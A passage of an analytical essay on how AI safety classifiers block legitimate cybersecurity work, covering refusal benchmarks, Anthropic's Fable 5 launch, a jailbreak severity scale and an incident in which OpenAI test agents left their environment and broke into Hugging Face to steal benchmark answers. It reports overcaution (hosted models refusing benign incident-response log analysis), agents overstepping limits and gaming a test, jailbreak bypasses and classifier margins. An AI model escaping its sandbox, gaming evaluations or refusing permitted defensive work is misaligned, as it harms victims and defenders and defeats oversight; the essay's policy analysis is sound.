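| Accept all analysis, refuse everything else | 73.3% | 100% | 0.733 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 100% | 0.555 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.376 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% | 0 |

No model did better than the rule in the first row, which is based only on the type of request. Among the models that allowed some risky work, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the safer proofs but 75.8% of the more dangerous ones.

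The number of mistakes depends on which proofs of concept a policy allows. Under a policy that forbids all of them, GPT-6 Astra made only five mistakes in 1,290 tasks, all of them refusals to analyse code. Under the experts' distinction between safe and risky proofs of concept, it made 162. The benchmark is also lenient in one respect, because it counts every refusal to provide an exploit as correct, including exploits a hired penetration tester would need. The experts' ratings are uncertain too. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky.

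Opus 5.5 has a more basic problem, since it refused nearly half of the analysis tasks, which are the ordinary work of finding flaws in code. But that refusal rate overstates the loss to customers. Whenever the service switched to a fallback model, Opus 5, Saebo and colleagues stopped the task and recorded a refusal. All but five of Opus 5.5's refusals were recorded this way, and in those cases a customer might still have received an answer from the weaker model.

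The tasks are much closer to attacks than many of the students' questions were, so these rates are not evidence that refusals have increased since 2024. They do show that the source of refusals has changed. Campbell and colleagues studied how models had learned to refuse, but here providers' filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the hosted models' refusals, and the models themselves declined only 28 times. For current hosted models, a defender's chance of getting help on such tasks depends almost entirely on the classifier.

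GPT-6 Astra's filter stopped nearly every refused task immediately, while Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (fragments of text) before a block. In 12 refused tasks, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof or exploit in its workspace. A block that late may not keep the code from an attacker, and an honest user still loses the rest of the session.

The open-weight models, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, refused almost nothing (15 tasks in total). Each completed about 60% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. Attackers whom the hosted models refuse can therefore readily use these models instead.

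Saebo and colleagues also tested whether a user's stated background changes the result, using five models and 50 of the pieces of software. They added introductions in which the user claimed, for example, to work on the software's security team or to have a client's written permission. The introductions hardly changed the results for three models. Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe tasks, between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the introduction, compared with 53.4% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of correct refusals on risky tasks fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

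The penalty that Campbell and colleagues found for claiming authorisation therefore does not apply to language models in general. It reappeared in one of the five models, where it affected between two and twelve of 73 safe tasks, and each model attempted each task only once. Terra shifted further in the other direction, which shows the danger of giving weight to an unverified claim, since the same words would have helped an attacker.

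## Claude Fable 5 and the decision to block harmless requests

If the tests by Saebo and colleagues are a good guide, how many defenders a provider blocks depends mostly on how strictly it sets its classifiers. Anthropic set them very strictly when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests, and accepted this so that the public could use the model for other work. Three days later the US government restricted the model anyway, after learning that researchers had found a way past the classifiers.

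### The launch

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public since April, but hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. The new classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

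Anthropic published several test results at launch. In its own hacking tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, though these tests included no attempts to evade the classifiers. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for finding weaknesses, and found no universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. However, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

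Anthropic also tested Fable against an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to complete a simple task, such as encrypting files on a remote server. The attacker could go back and start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted this attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak.

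All of these tests checked for false negatives. The only figure Anthropic gave that bears on false positives is that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average during early use of the model.

### What the 5% figure measures

The 5% figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate. It also combines blocks for hacking with those for biology, chemistry and distillation. A session with ten blocks counts the same as a session with one. The average also includes people who use Fable for tasks such as writing letters or analysing sales figures and never ask about security.

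A low overall trigger rate is compatible with a high false positive rate for security work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Fable handles one million sessions, of which 20,000 involve security work and 200 of those are malicious. The classifiers trigger in 40,000 sessions, or 4% of the total. If 12,000 of these are security sessions, including all 200 malicious ones, then the classifiers have interrupted 11,800 of the 19,800 legitimate security sessions, or about 60%. Anthropic could still truthfully report that the classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions.

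Users complained quickly. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged that many considered the safeguards "overly broad". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, citing an attempt to ask "What is protein?" as an example. At first, Anthropic had also silently lowered the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models. After a strong backlash, it announced the day after launch that it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead. The change also affects error counts, because users can't report false positives they can't see.

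The commentator Zvi defended Anthropic's choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Zvi argued that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so without strict filters the public would have stayed on Opus for all requests instead of about 5%. Zvi wants Anthropic to cut that share to 1% and then 0.1%, because most requests are not malicious, but understands why it prioritized avoiding false negatives.

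This argument is good for most customers but weaker for security staff, because the work they most wanted to do with Fable went to Opus. They had gained little from the launch and now also faced interruptions. Zvi's comparison also leaves out a third option, releasing Fable with the same filters and letting verified defenders switch them off. Anthropic had done this for a small group through Mythos 5 and planned to extend it, but in June most security teams could not apply.

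### Four categories and the margin around them

When Fable returned in July, Anthropic published the guide that sorts security work into four categories. These categories are effectively the classifiers' instructions, though Anthropic warned that it might change them.

| Category | Two examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs to hide a break-in | Block everything |
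| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; testing the security of industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Installing security patches; analysing logs | Allow everything, so that any block is a mistake |

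The prohibited category covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of this work, such as evading security software or moving data out of a network, to check that their own alarms work. The benign category includes log analysis, but hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's responders when they submitted the logs of an attack.

The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding is especially hard to apply because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. When a user uploads code, nobody yet knows whether it contains an easy flaw, a difficult one or none. A classifier must either predict the difficulty from the request, or assess what the model finds and withhold it if it is high-risk.

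The safety margin includes many of the low-risk requests and some benign ones. It is meant to catch harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise misjudge and to limit what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and every truly harmful request deserves at least 70. A provider with no margin would block requests that score 70 or higher. If someone found a jailbreak that lowered every score by 20 points, a harmful request that deserves 75 would score 55 and get through.

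If the provider blocks at 40 instead, it blocks the same request despite the disguise. The jailbreak now unlocks only requests that would score between 40 and 60 without it, nearly all of them harmless. But the provider also blocks every honest request that scores between 40 and 70, even when no one is using a jailbreak. A jailbreak that lowered scores by more than 30 points would still let harmful requests through, so the margin makes attacks harder without ruling them out.

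Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, the company believed that every jailbreak of Fable reported by then had reached only the margin.

### The Amazon report and the export order

One of those jailbreaks led to the model's suspension. Researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude through Bedrock, had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and sent Anthropic an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

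The directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said that evening that the letter contained no details of the government's concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It complied but called the order a misunderstanding. Over the next two weeks it reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

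Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one attack that the developers knew about when they trained the classifier, and a new technique might succeed much more often. The company also said that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. Even a small increase can affect many people, because coding is a common use of these models. If users sent ten million harmless coding requests a day, flagging another 0.1% of them would interrupt 10,000 more requests each day.

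According to paddo, many users became convinced in July that Anthropic had made Fable less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model itself was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### A real bypass that gave attackers nothing new

Nobody disputes that the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards. Whether this put anyone in danger depends on uplift, meaning how much the model added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic gave the same code to weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who wanted these results on 12 June could have got them from several other products without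 a jailbreak.

In the formula for net benefit, this means that nearly every blocked attacker could find a substitute, so each block prevented almost no harm. On Anthropic's own evidence, the new classifier therefore seems to do more harm than good, because it interrupts ordinary programmers while reliably blocking requests that posed little added risk.

There are two arguments for the decision. Someone who spent longer with the Amazon researchers' method, or used it on more difficult software, might have found flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic saw no sign of such abilities in the researchers' report, but closing the gap was a sensible precaution if it could not rule them out. The classifier may also have been a condition of restoring access to the model. Anthropic developed it in close cooperation with the government, and access returned only once it was ready. Defenders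 who wanted to use Fable were better off with more false positives than without the model.

### The case for the order and the case against it

*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains why a government might have intervened. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release to the public. If people can easily get past the safeguards on Fable 5, the public effectively has Mythos 5, and a government would be expected to act on a comparable danger from any other technology.

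The government also had to decide quickly and with little information. Fable launched only seven days after President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to hand over new models 30 days before their general release. Anthropic says that officials helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but on 12 June they could not yet know the extent of the new bypass. A suspension could be lifted later, but an attacker would keep any list of unknown flaws they had already collected.

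Anthropic replied that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all new releases across the industry would stop, since every provider's safeguards have some narrow weakness. The company objected to an order without stated evidence or a transparent legal process, not to government control as such. Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyber and other risks.

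For defenders, the more practical objection is that the order took away the strongest tools available to them. Anthropic said that the behaviour in the Amazon report was what "the defenders who keep systems safe" do every day, so the order also treated their normal work as evidence of danger. The partners in Project Glasswing, who were using Mythos 5 to secure critical software, lost the most. They already worked without Fable's cyber safeguards, so a weakness in those safeguards was not new evidence about the version they had. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the wider group of partners, including those abroad.

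Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were worried about the underlying model and who could reach it, and took the jailbreak as a sign that Anthropic controlled access less well than they had thought. But a rule based on nationality was badly suited to that problem. If Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, it would have stopped a German hospital's security team and left an American criminal with full access.

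According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the safeguards in place on 12 June were already good, and the order rested on a mistaken impression of how serious the bypass was. A competent test by CAISI before the order might then have avoided 19 days of disruption.

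### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had been hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

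An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further than tools already available | Work at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
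| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level. However, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further assessment, however broad, easy or well known it is. A zero on any other axis only lowers the total. Poor output reduces the capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed exploits but only two work, and only an expert can tell which two, the attacker still needs an expert.

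Assessors may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix it quickly, or if it became much worse when combined with another weakness.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, if a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have provided a real capability gain. An assessor would then have scored the other three axes and assigned a higher level. If the same jailbreak found the flaw today, the assessment would stop at the first axis.

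The Amazon bypass would presumably be rated CJS-0 by this standard, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was sound. That rating would have given the government a reason not to act, and Anthropic a reason not to train a classifier that blocks more harmless code.

When several companies measure jailbreaks against existing tools, a behaviour stops counting as a capability gain once any one company's model helps with the same kind of attack. Each company can then point to the others and rate its own jailbreak as harmless. That rating is correct for each additional jailbreak, since closing one product would not stop an attacker. But all of the companies together could have withheld the ability, and the scale gives none of them a reason to be the first to withhold it.

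### Whether developers can grade themselves

The decisive score also leaves a developer the most room for judgement, because it has to choose which other tools to compare, how hard to try with them, and whether their results are as good. In June, Anthropic made that comparison while its most valuable public product was off the market, and concluded that the jailbreak didn't matter. It may well have been right. Outsiders could test its specific claim that eight named models can write the demonstration, because those models were commercially available. But they would need the Amazon report to see which code to use, so only people who have it could catch an error or a lie.

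The rule that assessors may only raise a level guards against a company calculating an embarrassing score and then talking it down. It does not correct a capability gain that was scored too low in the first place. On the discoverability axis, a technique scores lower if its finder keeps it confidential than if it is public. This is reasonable because fewer attackers know the technique, but it also gives companies an incentive to persuade researchers to stay quiet.

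Sharing the grading with partners helps only somewhat. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Claude or to models of their own, and a severe rating for one company's jailbreak could lead regulators to act against the others. But the Amazon researchers reported a weakness in a product their employer sells, and competitors may also be glad to find fault with each other.

A government body or an independent laboratory would have less at stake in a low score. Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes. It also invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. These measures are useful checks on false negatives, but they don't address false positives, and no equivalent scale exists for mistaken blocks. Outsiders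 can attack Fable from an ordinary account and see whether its safeguards fail, but only Anthropic has the records showing how many incident responders or programmers it has blocked. An outside tester allowed to sample blocked requests, under the same privacy rules as Anthropic's staff, could grade those too.

### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the classifiers now work in two stages. A probe first reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the second stage on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks done by agents.

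The main change for defenders is that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but still not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. This rule is much simpler than the earlier distinction between easy and difficult flaws, and a classifier can apply it by checking what the user has uploaded. However, it still blocks defenders who need to check software they have bought, since vendors rarely provide the source code.

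Anthropic's tests suggest that the new line adds little risk. In one test, models had to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then build an exploit for it. Mythos 5.1, which shows what the model can do without safeguards, caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, and the less capable Claude Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, which supplied known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131. The stronger model's advantage was in exploiting flaws, so letting the public use it to find them gave attackers little that Opus 5 did not already offer.

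Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at its launch, but still more than Opus 5. It kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. The two published comparisons are consistent with this expectation. Fable 5.1 blocked searches for flaws in source code less often than Fable 5 and about as often as Opus 5. It blocked purely defensive work, such as secure coding and incident response, significantly less often than Fable 5 but more often than Opus 5.

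The second comparison used real traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and another language model decided which sessions were purely defensive. Real traffic is better evidence than invented prompts, but it leaves out defenders who had stopped bringing such work to Claude because the older models' safeguards kept blocking it. The language model also applied Anthropic's policy, so hired penetration testers do not count as wrongly blocked. The same problem affects the result for harmful requests, where Anthropic reports that the classifiers reached the top of its scale. Its set of harmful requests includes high-risk dual-use work, so some of the requests counted as caught would come from honest professionals.

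The same document gives a much lower figure from a general test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects of all kinds. Fable 5.1 declined none of these requests when developers called it directly, and 0.34% of them on Anthropic's website. Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result shows only that the trained model rarely declines harmless requests. When a security engineer's request is blocked on Fable, the block almost certainly comes from a classifier, which the test did not include.

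The looser settings do not seem to have made Fable 5.1 easier to break. It held out about as well as Fable 5 against the automated attacker with 400 attempts. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by dividing the work between Fable 5.1 and a weaker model, which supplied the most dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it did not present this as a test result.

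Another company, Gray Swan, tried to extract information with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. paddo points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful break ran on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. A persistent attacker may therefore still get help from Claude, but from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable.

### Fable 5.2 and the missing denominator

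Anthropic loosened the classifiers again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. They still block penetration testing and exploit writing, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need such work to its verification programmes.

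A fall of 60% must have spared many defenders, since most blocked requests are probably harmless. But the figure is relative, so without knowing how often Fable 5.1 blocked security work, nobody can tell whether the new rate is 20% or 2%. The 60% figure also can't be combined with the launch figure of under 5%, which concerned a different model and counted sessions.

The number of blocks is also a very poor measure of whether the classifier still catches attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 security requests, 950 harmless and 50 malicious, and that Fable 5.2 blocks 400 from the same traffic. Fable 5.2 might be blocking all 50 malicious requests and 350 harmless ones, or 400 harmless ones and no malicious ones. Blocks would fall by 60% in either case. Anthropic therefore needs separate tests, like those it ran for Fable 5.1, to support its claim that the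 safeguards are equally robust.

The new model may also weaken the reasoning behind the rule on source code. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. An unnamed security company told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If that holds up, the public can no longer find flaws equally well with other models, and unrestricted searches of source code would help attackers somewhat. Defenders would also be unable to find and fix most of those bugs without such a model, so the benefit to them would rise along with the benefit to attackers.

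### The pause on new releases

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found that these "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, likewise reported that Anthropic had stopped general release so that safety measures could keep up with development.

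Amodei announced a second, separate delay in the same essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The training delay is provisionally due to end in January, while the pause on releases has no end date and depends on the classifiers.

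In his statement, Amodei did not specify whether the hacking or the biology classifiers fell short, or whether they missed too many harmful requests or blocked too many harmless ones. The statement does not necessarily conflict with what Anthropic had said about Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, because a classifier that misses one attack in a hundred may be good enough for a model only slightly better than its rivals but far from good enough for one that can do much more damage with each miss.

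Anthropic faced a similar problem in June and chose to release the model with a wider margin, which it could have tried again. Perhaps a margin wide enough for the next model would have blocked so much ordinary work that few people would have wanted it, but Amodei did not give this as a reason. His general principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is that the danger of cyberattacks depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". On that view, a company whose safeguards aren't ready should wait.

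Waiting to release the new model withholds it from every legitimate user, including those who would never have triggered a classifier. This produces no false positives in the usual sense, because users can't send requests to a model they can't access. Zvi's comparison from June now describes what customers have, which is the older model for all their requests. The pause covers only general release, so defenders may lose less than others if Anthropic gives selected organisations early access, as it did with Mythos Preview.

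How much protection the pause provides depends on Anthropic's competitors. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, and only Anthropic's customers will still be waiting.

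## The Hugging Face intrusion and the responders who were refused

In July 2026, less than two weeks after Fable 5 became available again, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its security staff asked hosted models to help investigate the intrusion, and the models refused much of the work. Critics of strict safeguards often cite the case, but the attacking models had been running with reduced safeguards.

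### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it reduced their refusals of hacking requests and switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The models left their test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to copy them without anyone telling them to.

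The prototype caused most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

### Which models refused

Hugging Face needed to know which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, what it had changed, and which of its actions were decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team first sent this material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked it, so the team ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

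The disclosure did not name the models that refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's later report. They therefore helped with some of it. Opus is the fallback for Fable, so switching to Opus, the weaker model, would probably not have solved the problem.

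Even a very accurate classifier can disrupt this kind of work. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) sorts about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). If the team had sent one request for each cluster and the classifier had wrongly blocked 1% of them, the account of the attack would have had about 63 gaps, any of which could have hidden a stolen key. The real rate must have been far higher if the models refused "a large part" of the work.

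### The time lost and the harm done

Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. This compares analysis by AI agents with the usual methods, so it doesn't show how much time the company lost to the refusals. The company has not said how long it spent on the hosted models or on setting up GLM-5.2, but the dates set a rough limit.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | First attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
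| 11–12 (a weekend) | Agents gain administrator-level access |
| 13 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and its analysis with GLM-5.2 |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were responsible and tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the failed attempts, the switch and the first analysis probably took no more than about three days. The refusals may have delayed the responders by only a few hours.

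It is also unclear whether the intruder was still active when the models refused. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, places the refusals in the middle of the incident response. But Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 over the full log, which it could do only after the last recorded action. If it gave the hosted models the same log, the refusals slowed the investigation and clean-up without giving the intruder more time in its systems.

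That work was still urgent, because a stolen key remains usable until someone revokes it. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs only after an alert on 19 July, so the source of the attack was active for several days after the last recorded action. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

No published account attributes further damage to the refusals. Hugging Face found that the intruder had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the benchmark, and had not tampered with any public models. According to Lee, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover benchmark code from rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), a problem unrelated to the refusals.

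Hugging Face may have lost more time to problems with its own alerts than to the refusals. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

The intrusion did little harm partly because of luck. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out. A criminal demanding a ransom would not have been so careful. Hugging Face also had another model to use. A company without one might have needed days for the analysis, while these agents took less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of machines.

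### Anthropic's policy and its classifiers

About two weeks before the refusals, Anthropic published a guide to Fable 5's classifiers that listed log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign. Blocking Hugging Face's log analysis was therefore an error even under Anthropic's own policy.

The guide defines benign work largely by its purpose, but a classifier has to judge the material it receives. Thousands of attack commands sent by an automated program look much like an attack in progress. Some of the intruder's code was encrypted and split into pieces, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to decipher most of it. A request to decode a hostile program looks similar whether the user found the program or wrote it.

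Anthropic's wide safety margin and the classifier it had just added after the Amazon report may also have contributed to the blocks. Hugging Face's experience shows that a responder could not rely on Anthropic's list of permitted uses, though it leaves unclear which of these factors caused the blocks.

Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. Forlini's articles include no reply from Anthropic. Fable 5.1, released about seven weeks after the disclosure, has looser classifiers that would probably have helped Hugging Face, but Anthropic may have loosened them for other reasons.

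OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its verified access scheme and encouraged other defenders to join. Verified access should help Hugging Face in a future incident, but it does nothing for a victim that has not applied.

The intrusion led to looser safeguards for one victim, but OpenAI was at the same time making them stricter for most other defenders, partly because of what it had learned from the incident. In September, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and acknowledged that they could interrupt defensive security work.

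### Why both sides cite the case

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026), AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng argues that a closed model launched the attack, other closed models failed to help because of their guardrails, and an open model helped instead. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that it makes no sense to restrict American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

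Sacks's argument is convincing for log analysis. An attacker gains little from having a model explain an attack that has already happened, and anyone who wants such help can get it from GLM-5.2. Blocking this work therefore prevents almost no harm. The argument is weaker for building difficult exploits or running a long break-in, where the best hosted models were still well ahead of the open ones.

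Ng's summary omits that OpenAI had switched off many of the attacking models' safeguards. The attack therefore shows what models of this class can do without those safeguards, which is the danger that supporters of strict safeguards want to prevent. It does not show that the safeguards on commercial models failed. Without human direction, the agents found and used previously unknown flaws and broke into a company with a professional security team. Criminals with the same models and settings could choose targets that matter more than the answers to a test.

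GLM-5.2, the open model that helped Hugging Face, can also help attackers. Axios reported that some hackers got past its refusals simply by saying they wanted to protect their company.

The incident also counts against the proposal to loosen the blocks and rely on monitoring, because monitoring without blocks worked poorly here. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop. OpenAI did not link its models to the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. However, OpenAI was watching a research system and may watch its customers' accounts more closely.

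### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

In September, OpenAI said it believed, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the incident. Its technical report gives three pieces of evidence.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | They would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe | The report does not give the share of answers flagged |
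| Instructions and software used in Codex, OpenAI's coding product | The tendency to attack outside systems can fall to less than 1% of its earlier level | The experiments were preliminary, and "can" suggests a favourable case |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | It would have missed some, and OpenAI only recommends this mode to customers |

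The classifier result is the most persuasive, because classifiers could have stopped the models before they began. ExploitGym's tasks require exploits, which commercial models seldom provide. But these classifiers would have prevented the intrusion by blocking an authorised security test, so the same block would also have hindered defenders.

The other two results are weaker evidence of prevention. If the models would otherwise try to attack outside systems in half of their runs (an invented rate), and the Codex instructions cut this to 0.5%, running each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks once would still produce four or five attempts. The agents also shared stolen credentials with each other, so one success could have helped many of them.

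The auto-review test is also limited because OpenAI applied the reviewer to runs that had already taken place. It shows which actions the reviewer would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done after being stopped. These agents were unusually persistent and might have looked for another route. To account for this, OpenAI started its later tests just after a reviewer had rejected an action. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in these tests, and OpenAI found it consistently more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect such restrictions.

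The prototype that led the attack also has no commercial version. OpenAI could have put classifiers in front of it, but nobody knows how it would have behaved after the safety training that released models receive.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents in the incident acted and worked together. But OpenAI itself ran the retrospective tests in the technical report, and it has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safe.

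OpenAI's claim is plausible for the incident as it happened, in which nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards. It applies much less to a criminal who wants to break into a company and can disguise the request, try again or open another account.

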